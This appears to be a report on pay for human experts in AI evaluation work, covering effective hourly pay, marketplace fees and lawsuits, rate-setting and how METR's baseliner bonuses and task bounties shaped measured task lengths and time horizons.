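Suppose a contractor joins a project that advertises $90 an hour. The other inputs are invented:

- The contractor spends six unpaid hours on applications, including some for other projects that came to nothing.
- Training for the project takes another four unpaid hours.
- The contractor works on tasks for ten hours a week, but one of those hours exceeds the time caps and goes unpaid.
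- Reading messages and looking for new tasks takes half an hour a week, also unpaid.

If the project lasts w weeks, effective hourly pay is 90 × 9w ÷ (10 + 10.5w).

| Length of project | Paid hours | All hours | Amount received | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9 | 20.5 | $810 | $40 |
| 4 weeks | 36 | 52 | $3,240 | $62 |
| 12 weeks | 108 | 136 | $9,720 | $71 |

An early cancellation lowers effective pay the most, because the contractor has already spent ten unpaid hours on applications and training. Those hours matter less as a project goes on, but effective pay never rises above about $77 an hour, because each week still includes an hour and a half of unpaid work.

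For the four-week project, the contractor would owe about $458 in self-employment tax, leaving $53.50 an hour before income tax. An employee would need a wage of about $58 an hour to keep the same amount.

Effective hourly pay doesn't account for time that the contractor kept free but couldn't fill. If the listing had suggested 15 hours a week for eight weeks, the contractor might have expected $10,800. The contractor actually worked ten hours a week for four weeks and received $3,240, which is 30% of that amount.

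An organiser could fix most of this by paying for training, messages and overruns. The four-week project would then have 46 paid hours and cost $4,140, and effective pay would rise to about $80. Raising the advertised rate to $115 and leaving those hours unpaid would cost the organiser the same and pay the contractor the same, but the contractor's effective pay would then depend on how much unpaid work there turned out to be. Paying for the extra hours is therefore usually better, unless the organiser needs a high advertised rate to attract attention.

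### What marketplaces pay out and charge

Mercor reported in November 2026 that it paid out more than $4 million a day and that its average contracted rate was $90 an hour. About a year earlier, Felicis had put Mercor's daily payouts at $1.5 million.

Sacra estimates that Mercor pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors and keeps the rest for costs and profit. If the same share applied to hourly work, a client would pay about $129–150 an hour for an expert who receives $90. Hiring through Mercor would then raise the $7,700 budgeted for hourly pay on a 16-hour task to $11,000–12,800.

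This markup is an average across the company. Mercor (2026) describes invoicing clients under several complex billing structures, so two clients could pay different amounts for the same expert's time. Mercor also sells ready-made datasets, and if these are more profitable than hourly work, the markup on hourly work is lower than the average. An evaluator should ask for a quote that separates the expert's pay from the marketplace's fee. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell what the experts were offered, which readers of the results may want to know.

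The fee pays for work that an organiser would otherwise have to do, such as finding candidates, interviewing them and sending money to dozens of countries. Finding candidates can itself be expensive. For the software project, Mercor offers up to $440 per successful referral, which is four hours' pay at the top of the advertised range.

Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $1 billion a year. If contractors receive 60–70% of that, payouts would be $1.6–1.9 million a day, slightly above Felicis's figure. Payouts of $4 million a day would imply gross revenue of $2.1–2.4 billion a year if the contractors' share has not changed. Sacra also estimates annual revenue of $1.5 billion at Scale AI, $1.2 billion at Surge AI and $1.1 billion at Handshake. Gross revenue includes the money that goes to contractors, so these figures are a better measure of demand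 for the work than of what the companies keep.

Published averages for Mercor's pay differ. Mercor reported average earnings of more than $95 an hour in July 2026, EconoTimes gave $110 for October, and Mercor's site listed $90 in November. The mix of projects may have changed, or the averages may measure different things.

An average across contracts can be much higher than an average across hours. If one lawyer works five hours at $400 an hour and nine generalists each work 100 hours at $55, the average across the ten contracts is $89.50 an hour, but the average across hours is about $57. Mercor's "average contracted rate" could be either. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* gives a national average of $31 an hour for freelance AI trainers in early 2026, and the thousands of people on Musen earned less.

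The size of a marketplace's network is an even weaker guide to how many people work through it. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network as "getting paid". At $90 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 311,000 hours a week, enough for about 21,000 people working 15 hours each. That is less than half of one per cent of the network. The rest either work much less or, more likely, signed up and are not currently working. An organiser who needs 20 practising virologists should ask how many the marketplace has recently paid, rather than how many have a profile.

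### Lawsuits over contractor status and unpaid time

US employees have rights to a minimum wage and overtime that independent contractors lack. Workers have sued Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, arguing that the companies misclassified them as contractors.

The case that has progressed furthest is against Scale AI, which Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleges that Scale recruited people by promising $25–40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when their work exceeded set time limits (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). It also alleges that Scale took regular screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice.

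Scale disputed the claims but agreed to settle for $12.5 million without admitting liability. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, published by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because Scale settled, no court decided whether these workers were employees. The US Department of Labor dropped a separate investigation into Scale and two staffing companies, according to Gazetteer SF.

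The dispute turned on California's ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, a company must prove all three of the following:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

Organisations that run human baselines could have trouble with this test too. They may record people's screens, forbid certain tools and set time limits, all for good scientific reasons, but a court could still see these rules as control. An organisation that mainly evaluates AI models may also find it hard to argue that the work is outside its usual business. An accountant with her own practice would meet the third condition more easily than a graduate student who spends 20 hours a week on benchmark tasks, but meeting that condition alone would not be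 enough. Anyone hiring California residents should get legal advice before recruiting, especially for a long project.

The case against Surge AI makes similar claims. It began in a California state court in May 2025 as a proposed class action, in which one worker seeks to represent others. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the complaint accuses Surge of deliberately misclassifying its annotators and gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, adds in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that Surge allegedly did not pay workers for required training or for time spent getting to know projects, and gave them little control over their assignments, pay or deadlines. It is unclear how Surge has responded or how far the case has progressed.

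In the newest case, *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The plaintiff sued in a federal court in Texas in May 2026. If all of the $4 million Mercor pays out each day were wages subject to the 7.65% employer's tax, the company would owe about $110 million a year. The real figure would be lower because many of its contractors live outside the United States.

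Mercor responded in June by asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide the claim instead of a court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Granting the request would settle only who hears the case, not whether Mercor's experts are contractors or employees.

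## Why pay differs with an expert's background

A physician and a biologist who grade a model's answers do much the same job, but the physician usually earns more, mainly because physicians can earn more elsewhere. The more an expert could earn by spending the same hours on other work (their outside option), the more an evaluator has to offer.

### The lowest rate an expert will accept

An expert gains from taking a job when:

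rate × paid hours ≥ outside option × all hours + compensation for bad terms

Economists call the last item a compensating differential, which is extra pay for an unpleasant or risky feature of a job. In evaluation work, that feature could be constant screen recording, a strict confidentiality agreement or the chance that the project ends early. The differential can also be negative, since many people would accept lower pay to work from home at hours they choose.

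Suppose a software engineer could earn $82.68 an hour elsewhere. A quarter of US software developers earn more than that, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes official wage data. A baselining job offers 20 paid hours and requires three unpaid ones, and the engineer wants an extra $200 in total to accept screen recording and a ban on AI tools. The lowest acceptable rate is (82.68 × 23 + 200) ÷ 20, or about $105 an hour. If the organiser paid for all 23 hours, that rate would fall to about $91.

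That is the minimum rate, and the maximum is what the work is worth to the buyer, or what the buyer can afford if that is less. Any rate between the two leaves both sides better off, and the final rate depends on who has more bargaining power.

An expert's ordinary wage is only a rough guide to the lowest rate they will accept. A salaried engineer usually can't get paid by their employer for an extra evening hour, so their alternative to contract work may be rest or an unpaid side project. A physician can more often take another paid shift.

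### Engineers, postdocs and physicians compared

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives median hourly pay of $65.38 for software developers and $130.33 for physicians. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stipend scale is a good guide to pay for postdocs, who are researchers with a doctorate in temporary training posts. NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026) lists a stipend of $63,480 for first-year postdocs on these awards, or $30.52 an hour for a standard 2,080-hour year.

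Mercor's standing listings, which cover both training and evaluation work, offer $70–150 an hour for a *Software Engineering Expert*, $70–105 for a *Biology Expert* and $115–150 for a *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*.

| Expert | Ordinary hourly pay | Evaluation pay | Ratio | Ratio at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $65.38 | $70–150 | 1.07–2.29 | 1.68 |
| Biology postdoc, first year | $30.52 | $70–105 | 2.29–3.44 | 2.87 |
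| Physician | $130.33 | $115–150 | 0.88–1.15 | 1.02 |

Experts with better-paid outside options also earn more for evaluation work, with postdocs earning least and physicians most in both columns. The gap is narrower for evaluation work, where physicians earn only about 1.5 times as much as first-year postdocs, compared with 4.3 times as much ordinarily.

The engineer's ratio is above one partly because buyers want above-median developers. A tenth of developers earn more than $103.21 an hour. The middle of Mercor's range is only 7% above that figure, and METR's base rate of $100 is slightly below it.

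The postdoc's ratio is high because a stipend is a poor measure of what a biologist could earn. Postdocs accept low pay in return for training and a chance at a permanent research job. Biochemists and biophysicists, many of whom work in industry, earn a median of $61.26 an hour. Using that wage instead of the stipend would lower the ratio to 1.43. Many postdocs also work more than 40 hours a week. At 50 hours, the stipend comes to about $24 an hour and the ratio rises to 3.6.

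A ratio of about one for physicians is more surprising, since contract work comes without benefits. It may reflect which physicians apply. Mercor accepts final-year residents and fellows, who are still in training and earn far less than the median. Among fully trained doctors, the median is about $101 for paediatricians and $238 for cardiologists, so Mercor's top rate of $150 is a raise for most paediatricians and a large cut for most cardiologists. The average for physicians is therefore a poor guide for an evaluator who needs cardiologists.

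People who would have to give up a job to do evaluation work would also lose its benefits, which make up 30% of private employers' labour costs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). If that share held for every occupation, a wage of $65.38 would mean about $93 in total compensation, and the engineer's ratio would fall from 1.68 to 1.18. The physician's would fall to 0.71, although benefits are probably a smaller share of a physician's pay. The 30% already includes the employer's payroll taxes, so adding them separately would count them twice. Someone who does evaluation work in the evenings keeps the benefits of their main job, so their ratio needs no adjustment.

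Worse terms do not always bring higher pay. Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)* requires at least 20 hours a week, full screen recording and a confidentiality agreement. The job pays $75–90 an hour, according to *ML Research Engineer*, another Mercor posting for it. METR offered $100 an hour plus bonuses for baselining that contractors could do on their own time, with a minimum of 16 hours in total. Mercor's job could still be more pleasant, because its baseliners may use AI assistants and METR's may not.

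### How many people have the skill

Scarcity raises pay only when buyers compete for the few people available. The United States has about 1.69 million software developers and 18,940 microbiologists, but the median microbiologist earns $42.30 an hour, a third less than the median developer.

In evaluation work, pay seems to be higher when the pool of candidates is narrower. Mercor's *STEM PhDs* offered $65–75 an hour to people with a graduate degree in biology, whereas Mercor's *Molecular Biologist* (2026) offered $105. Another Mercor posting titled *Molecular Biologist* requires a doctorate in a field such as virology or immunology. Applicants must also be "US persons", legally mainly citizens and permanent residents, and must live in a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). Each condition removes candidates, though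 the sensitivity of the subject may account for some of the extra pay.

Occupational statistics also overstate how many people can do a particular job. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the claims in AI-written research reports. In a pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about how models retrieve documents. Both subjects belong to language-model research, and an official survey would put specialists in either one in the same occupation.

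Some of the scarcity comes from the buyer's own rules. Mercor's standing listings exclude people on H-1B skilled-worker visas and foreign science graduates on temporary work permits. A university laboratory may have several qualified biologists whom Mercor can't take. An organiser short of candidates should check which conditions the evaluation needs before raising the rate.

### The buyer's budget and deadline

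An organization that needs experts quickly may have to pay more. In early 2025, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertised for people who could start as soon as possible and finish at least 16 hours of work by the end of January. METR noted that it had recently raised the pay. The deadline may have been the reason, but the old rate could equally have attracted too few good engineers.

Urgency doesn't always lead to high rates. Mercor's *Software Engineer (Bash and Shell Script)* listing offered $80–90 an hour for a short, intensive job on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI models. The rate was in the lower part of Mercor's range for software engineers, possibly because the client, an academic laboratory, had a limited budget.

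Huang and colleagues paid much less, about $30 an hour, for more than 400 hours of work. The same hours would have cost about $35,000 instead of $12,000 at the middle of Mercor's range for biologists. Several of the paper's authors work at Amazon, so a small budget is not the obvious explanation. The experts were PhD students, and the NIH stipend for a US doctoral student comes to about $14 an hour. They earned roughly twice that, a ratio between those of the engineer and the postdoc. By recruiting through universities, Huang and colleagues reached people who could earn much less elsewhere than most experts on a marketplace could.

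### Credentials and tested skill

Credentials are useful to a developer who will have to defend an evaluation's results, because outsiders can understand and check a claim that the physicians on a panel are board-certified and currently practising. Good scores on the developer's own screening test are less convincing unless the developer publishes the test.

For physicians, the licence also limits supply, so it's hard to separate what buyers pay for credibility from what they pay for scarcity. There is little sign that buyers pay extra for university prestige. The biology job at $65–75 asked for a degree from a top US university. Mercor's listing has a higher range, $70–105, and there the company tells biologists that where they trained matters less than whether they have designed and run experiments themselves.

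Baselining shows the same pattern. Mercor requires a top-100 university or experience at a leading technology company for a job that pays $75–90 an hour. METR offered a base rate of $100 an hour to anyone who did well enough on a paid sample task, regardless of formal credentials. These jobs also differ in other ways. Mercor's client would pay about $107–150 an hour with the markup implied by Sacra's estimates, which is more than METR's base rate, but the workers don't receive the markup.

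Credentials are also an imperfect guide to how well people do the work. Huang and colleagues required first-author publications and reviewing experience in the relevant field, but their experts classified only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly when they worked alone. Having the experts judge evidence and arguments from increasingly capable AI agents raised accuracy to 90.9% over four rounds, without a more prestigious panel. More senior people might not have helped, because faculty members in the pilot often paid less attention to fine details than students did.

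Testing candidates also costs money. In one software listing, Mercor pays candidates $200 for completing three interviews, whether or not it hires them. If it hired one in four, screening would cost $800 per hire, which would add $20 an hour to a 40-hour job and $80 an hour to a 10-hour one. Testing is therefore good value for long engagements, but an organiser who needs a few hours from each of many people may have to rely on credentials.

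An organiser can require a credential where the published claim depends on it, and pay a premium above the standard rate only for performance in the test. A higher rate for graduates of a famous university is justified only if they do better work or readers of the result care where they studied.

### Country, language and experience

Mercor's pay for physicians varies by country. Its *Physician (Generalist)* offered $150 an hour to generalists in the United States, Britain and Canada, while its *Healthcare Expert* offered $100 to international physicians. Both jobs involve judging a model's clinical answers. American physicians may judge the answers better if they follow American guidelines, but the simpler explanation is that the two groups have different outside options.

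The gap was larger in scientific programming. In 2025, Mercor advertised $20–35 an hour for PhD holders in India to evaluate scientific code, but $60–75 for "coding experts" who could still be working towards a degree. The data company iMerit says it bases individual rates partly on the local cost of living and market rates, alongside experience, skills and past performance (iMerit's *Payment Rates*).

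Speaking another language seems to add little to pay by itself. Mercor's listings for scientists who spoke English and either Thai or Italian started at $24.50 an hour, compared with $65 for a mathematics tutor with no second language. The top rate was $54 for Thai and $45.50 for Italian, perhaps because fewer scientists speak Thai. Many Thai and Italian speakers live in countries where scientists earn less than in the United States, so these rates may mainly reflect location. Pay can vary far more between platforms than between languages. For work in English, AITraining.jobs found median advertised rates from $12 on one platform to $160 on another.

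Experience raises pay in most ordinary jobs, but by very different amounts. An NIH postdoc with seven or more years' experience gets 21% more than a beginner, and the first two years add only $900 to the annual stipend. Software developers at the 90th percentile earn 2.6 times as much as those at the 10th, though part of the gap comes from differences in skill, employer and city. An experienced expert can earn more elsewhere whether or not the experience helps with the evaluation. Paying for 15 years in the field makes sense for judging a research plan, but is probably a waste for checking citations.

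### When the platform sets the price

Experts on a marketplace rarely negotiate. When a project begins, Mercor invites some of the people in its pool for that field to apply at a rate it has already set. They can apply or wait for another project, which may take from a week to several months.

Economists call a buyer's power to set wages monopsony power. They measure it by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the number of willing workers when one buyer changes its pay by 1%. If workers could easily switch to an equally good job, a small pay cut would drive nearly all of them away and the elasticity would be very high.

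*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much the supply of workers responds to pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. It used a statistical method to isolate differences in pay that did not simply reflect differences between tasks, and it reanalysed five experiments that had assigned pay at random. Both approaches gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a buyer who cuts pay by 10% loses only 1% of the workforce (VoxEU, *Monopsony in online labour markets*).

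A buyer has more power to hold down pay when workers respond less to it. In *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), Dube and colleagues describe a model in which the number of people who accept a job is proportional to w^η, where w is the pay and η is the elasticity. If each completed job is worth p to the buyer, the buyer's profit is proportional to (p − w) × w^η, which is highest when w = p × η ÷ (1 + η). The most profitable wage is therefore one eleventh of what the work is worth when η is 0.1, half when η is 1, and 80% when η is 4.

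Experts probably respond to pay more strongly than Mechanical Turk workers do. Someone considering 20 hours of work has good reason to compare platforms, and most experts have another income, so they can turn work down. But switching platforms is difficult because each one has its own interviews and checks, and nobody knows when the next project will come. This may explain part of the wide gap between platforms' rates.

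Asking experts to name their own price doesn't necessarily give them more bargaining power. iMerit considers both the rate a worker requested when joining and the rate the client set for the project, according to its *Rate Determination*. Workers can decline any offer, but an expert who asks for $50 has revealed their minimum without learning that the client would pay $90.

If a marketplace lowers an expert's rate without lowering the price it charges the evaluator, the marketplace keeps the difference and the evaluator may lose the experts with the best outside options. An evaluator who hires through a marketplace should therefore agree on a minimum rate for the experts as well as a total price.

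### Equal pay or individual rates

METR offered the same base rate to engineers anywhere in the world, although it might pay more to very skilled ones. The argument for equal pay is that a correct grade or a valid baseline is equally useful to the evaluation whoever produces it. A single published rate also saves time on negotiation, avoids resentment when contractors compare pay, and makes the results easier to interpret. If American baseliners earn $150 an hour and Indian baseliners $30, a difference in their scores could come from skill or from how hard they tried.

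The argument for matching each person's outside option is that the same budget buys more work. Suppose an evaluation needs 20 hours each from ten physicians in the United States and ten in countries where physicians earn less:

- Mercor's two rates, $150 and $100, would cost $50,000.
- Paying everyone $150 would cost $60,000.
- Paying everyone $100 would cost $40,000, but many of the Americans would refuse because it is well below the median physician's wage.

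A single low rate is a poor choice because it excludes the experts with the best-paid alternatives, even though it looks fair. NIH matches the normal salary of senior scientists on its fellowships, but only up to the top of its postdoc scale, $77,076 a year. A cap like this controls costs, but anyone who normally earns much more has to take a large pay cut.

For most evaluations, the better default is to pay every expert the same rate for the same task, set high enough to attract the group that is hardest to recruit. In the example, equal pay costs $10,000 more than individual rates, which is a modest price for giving every panel member the same incentive. Rates can differ between tasks, so a cardiologist who writes cases can earn more than a medical student who checks the formatting. If the budget can't cover equal pay, the organiser should set regional rates before recruiting and publish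 them, instead of bargaining with each expert.

### Setting a first offer and correcting it

1. **Describe the person the task needs.** List only the qualifications that affect the work or the published claim. Then find official wages for the closest occupation, and use the 75th or 90th percentile if the task needs someone better than average.
2. **Calculate the floor.** Estimate all the hours the job will take, including training and messages, and pay for as many of them as possible. Add something for bad terms. For the engineer with $82.68 an hour elsewhere, the result was $91 with every hour paid.
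3. **Compare the floor with current listings.** If competitors pay more, the offer probably has to rise. If they pay less, find out whom they actually hire before copying them, because they may be recruiting students or residents.
4. **Don't round the offer down.** Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, conclude that round-number wages have more to do with imprecise pay-setting by employers than with workers' preferences. If the calculation gives $105, there is little reason to offer $100.
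5. **Make the offer to a small batch.** Choose perhaps ten qualified people at random from the list of candidates. Record who replies, who accepts and why the others refuse.
6. **Correct the rate from the refusals.** If most people refuse and mention pay, raise the rate by 15–20% for the next batch and for everyone already working. If they mention the weekly hours or the confidentiality agreement, change those first. If the most experienced candidates refuse much more often than the others, the rate is too low even if enough people accept.
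7. **Correct the terms from the drop-outs.** People who accept and then leave within days have usually discovered something the offer did not tell them. Compare the hours they spent with the hours they were able to bill. If the two match, ask whether they found better-paid work, which would be a reason to raise the rate.
8. **Fix the rate before the main study begins.** Changing it halfway could change who takes part and how hard they try. If a change is unavoidable, record the date and the size of the increase.

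Ten offers are too few to estimate an acceptance rate precisely. If four people accept, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With 16 acceptances from 40 offers, the range is still 25% to 57%. Early on, people's reasons for refusing are therefore more informative than the acceptance rate.

If nearly everyone accepts quickly, the offer may have been too generous. On a small project, the organiser should normally keep the rate and start lower next time. Cutting the rate by $10 an hour on a 200-hour study saves only $2,000, and replacing a few people who leave because of the cut could cost more.

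## Choosing between hourly pay, fixed fees, bonuses and prizes

The choice between hourly pay and a fixed fee affects cost and quality, as in any job, but it can also distort an evaluation's result, because evaluators often want to measure the speed or persistence that the payment changes. Suppose one organiser pays $100 an hour and another pays $800 for a task that should take eight hours. An expert who finishes in five hours earns $500 from the first and $800 from the second, so the fixed fee gives experts more reason to work quickly.

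### Hourly pay and slow work

Hourly pay is a good default for careful work because it removes the financial reason to cut corners, but it also gives contractors no financial reason to finish.

In a METR experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour and found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Some readers objected that participants earned more by working slowly, and suggested a flat reward for each task and a bonus for speed.

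Becker and colleagues decided against bonuses for completed tasks because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces to collect more bonuses, or lowered their standards to finish sooner. The researchers expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond persuading people to take part. One developer later said they were too busy to drag out the work, but their fee went to their organisation, so the comment is weak evidence about people who kept the money.

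The objection is weaker than it looks because developers received the same hourly pay with and without AI. If they had stretched every task by 20%, both averages would have risen by 20% and the measured effect would have stayed the same. If they had added half an hour to every task, the effect would have shrunk. Averages of 100 and 119 minutes, for example, would have become 130 and 149, reducing the slowdown from 19% to 15%. Hourly pay could have exaggerated the slowdown only if developers dawdled more when they had AI, for example by sitting back while it wrote code. METR (2026) kept hourly pay in its follow-up study, at $50.

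Human baselines don't have this protection. If hourly pay makes every baseliner 20% slower, every model's time horizon rises by 20%. An organiser who pays baseliners by the hour therefore needs to give them another reason to work quickly.

### METR's pay formula for baseliners

In early 2025, METR offered baseliners $100 an hour and two bonuses. Both depended on H, the average number of hours that baseliners took to finish the task:

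- Everyone who completed the task received $50 × H.
- The fastest person to complete it received another $100 × H. If the task had a range of possible scores, this bonus went to the highest scorer instead.

If nobody succeeded, the baseliners split the bonus evenly.

Suppose three people complete a task in 4, 6 and 8 hours, so H is 6:

| Time taken | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour |
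|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $300 | $600 | $1,300 | $325 |
| 6 hours | $600 | $300 | – | $900 | $150 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $300 | – | $1,100 | $138 |

The slowest person earns $200 more than the middle finisher, although the middle finisher earns more per hour. Someone with other paid work waiting will care about hourly earnings and try to finish, but a person with nothing else to do that day gains by taking longer.

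Slow work also raises H, and with it everyone's bonuses. With three baseliners, one extra hour by any of them raises H by a third of an hour, which adds about $17 to each success bonus and $33 to the speed bonus. An extra hour is therefore worth about $117 to a successful baseliner who is not the fastest, and $150 to the fastest one, provided nobody overtakes them. The only financial reason to hurry is the risk of losing the $600, which doesn't motivate people who assume that a quicker colleague has already won. An organiser can remove the extra reward for slowness by fixing H in advance from a staff estimate.

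The speed bonus creates a different problem by rewarding work done during breaks. METR let baseliners stop the clock whenever they liked. Someone who works out a solution during a long walk gives up an hour or two of pay but has a better chance of winning $600. A screen recording would not show this work, and the measured time would be too short.

If all three baseliners fail after 4, 6 and 8 hours, and METR uses those times to calculate H, each gets $200 from the shared bonus. They earn $600, $800 and $1,000 in total, or $150, $133 and $125 an hour. Sharing the bonus makes baseliners more willing to attempt tasks that may be too hard for anyone. But a baseliner who suspects that everyone will fail earns the most per hour by giving up first.

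### Why baseliners gave up on long tasks

As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, METR designed its payments to produce as many successful attempts as possible. This gave struggling baseliners a strong reason to move on.

Suppose a baseliner is stuck on the six-hour task, has a one-in-four chance of solving it with four more hours of work, and is too late to win the speed bonus. Staying is worth $475, which is $400 in hourly pay plus a quarter of the $300 success bonus. The baseliner could instead start a new four-hour task with an 80% chance of success and a one-in-three chance of being fastest. Switching is worth $400 in hourly pay, $160 in expected success bonus and $133 in expected speed bonus, for a total of $693, or $218 more than staying for the same four hours.

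*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that baseliners were allowed to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, that they had a financial reason to do so, and that most attempts had to end at about eight hours. METR then averaged only the successful times. As a result, the contributor argues, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours could get much the same measured length as one that takes 1 to 100 hours.

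One of the METR study's authors replied that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and would have liked baselines for every task. At the early-2025 rate, the study's hours would have cost about $250,000, so METR probably paid less for many of those hours.

Weak incentives matter most when the baseliners' success rate is the standard for judging models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes such a standard. It defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model stops being more reliable than METR's baseliners, rather than the length at which it succeeds half the time.

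The calculation draws two lines, one for people and one for the model. Each has the form

log-odds of success = α + β log t

where t is the length of the task, α sets the height of the line and β is its slope, which is negative because longer tasks are harder. The lines cross where

log t = (α_model − α_human) ÷ (β_human − β_model)

When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing point can be enormous. The baseliners' slope was −0.38 and Claude Opus 4.5's was −0.40, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

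The post warns against taking that number seriously, and calculates what would happen if people had better reasons to persist. METR's baseliners had an estimated 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people could complete half of such tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, with no change in the model's own results.

The forecast in the same post was much less sensitive to the human baseline. With the measured baseline, the projected date for models to become more reliable than people at every task length was September 2026. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027.

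METR's usual 50% time horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, does not use people's success rates directly, so early quitting affects it only through estimated task lengths. Evaluators who want to track models against a fixed success rate therefore need persistent baseliners far less than those who want to claim that a model is more reliable than experts.

### How large a bonus has to be

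A bonus works only if it makes the extra effort worthwhile to the person doing the work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this when people can either accept an AI's advice or solve a problem themselves. If the effort of solving it is equivalent to λ in pay and the person succeeds with probability P, a bonus of λ ÷ P for a correct independent answer compensates them, on average, for trying.

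The same reasoning applies to the stuck baseliner. By staying on the task, they give up $293, the difference between the $693 from a new task and the $400 in hourly pay. To offset that loss with a one-in-four chance of success, the bonus would have to be $293 ÷ 0.25, or about $1,170, instead of $300. If the chance were one in ten, it would have to be $2,930. Bonuses of this size are expensive and make a lucky guess very profitable.

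A cheaper way to discourage baseliners from quitting a task early is to stop them from moving straight to another one. An organiser can give each person one task at a time, pay by the hour up to a fixed limit, and release the next task only when the person has succeeded or the limit has passed. Anyone who quits early then earns nothing more from the evaluation until the limit passes. Some people will still sit in front of a problem they have given up on, but the organiser should be able to see this in the screen recordings.

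Holstein and colleagues also tested three payment schemes on 180 people, who classified distorted images with the help of an AI system. Each scheme paid at most £1.80:

- One group earned £0.06 for every correct answer.
- Another earned £0.03 for every correct answer and £0.03 more if they had solved it independently.
- The last group earned £0.03 for every correct answer and £0.06 more for solving it independently, but only on images where the AI was not confident.

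The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow bad advice and increased the number of images that they and the AI together classified correctly. The bonus that applied to every image led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy. The task took minutes and needed no special knowledge, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to how a physician would respond to a bonus. But the schemes had the same maximum payout and differed in where they rewarded effort, which every organiser has to decide.

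Holstein and colleagues review earlier research which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better work. An extra $50 won't give a virologist knowledge of a technique they have never used, but it might well get a grader who is skimming 20-page answers to read them properly. Bonuses are therefore more useful for long reading and checking jobs than for tests of what people already know.

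### Paying by the finished task

A fixed fee gives the organiser a predictable budget and the expert a reason to work efficiently. It suits work that the organiser can check before paying, such as a written problem with a scoring rule. If the work takes longer than planned, the expert is not paid for the extra hours, so a fee that looks generous for a five-hour task may be poor pay if the task takes 20.

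When the goal is to measure how long people take to finish a task, a fixed fee would reward speed more evenly than METR's contest did. At $600 for the six-hour task, someone who takes four hours earns $150 an hour and someone who takes eight earns $75. Everyone earns more per hour by finishing sooner, whether or not anyone else is faster. But if the fee depends on success, people will avoid hard tasks, and if it doesn't, they can submit anything and leave.

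METR used two quite different ways to pay for new tasks. In an early call for programs with very difficult bugs, it offered contributors $60 an hour, with a minimum of $200, to put the material into METR's format. METR wanted bugs that would take an experienced programmer at least six hours to fix, and preferably more than 20, but the payment didn't depend on how long the bug took to fix.

METR's later bounty paid according to difficulty, at $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, and sometimes more for especially valuable tasks. If a bug would take a professional 20 hours to fix and a contributor spent three hours preparing it as a task, the early offer would have paid $200 and the bounty $6,000.

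The two offers were for somewhat different work, since the first paid for repackaging a bug the contributor already had and the second paid for developing a complete task. Still, the first was a poor way to attract the hardest problems, because someone with a six-hour bug and someone with a 40-hour bug would have earned the same if the repackaging took equally long.

METR paid more than $100,000 in bounties before it stopped accepting new submissions in November 2024. At the standard rate, $100,000 buys tasks with a combined length of about 333 hours, or roughly 42 eight-hour tasks.

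Paying by task length gives the task's author a reason to exaggerate it. An author who says an eight-hour task takes 12 hours gains $1,200. Padding the task is even safer than lying about it, because repeating a dull step ten times really does take longer than doing it once. A padded task would take a human a long time but might be easy for a model, which would inflate the model's measured time horizon.

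*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes a direct conflict of interest. METR required the author to recruit and manage the person who tested the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so those reported hours became METR's main source for estimating its length. The author is confident that both were honest but considers the arrangement unsound. METR's data also lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

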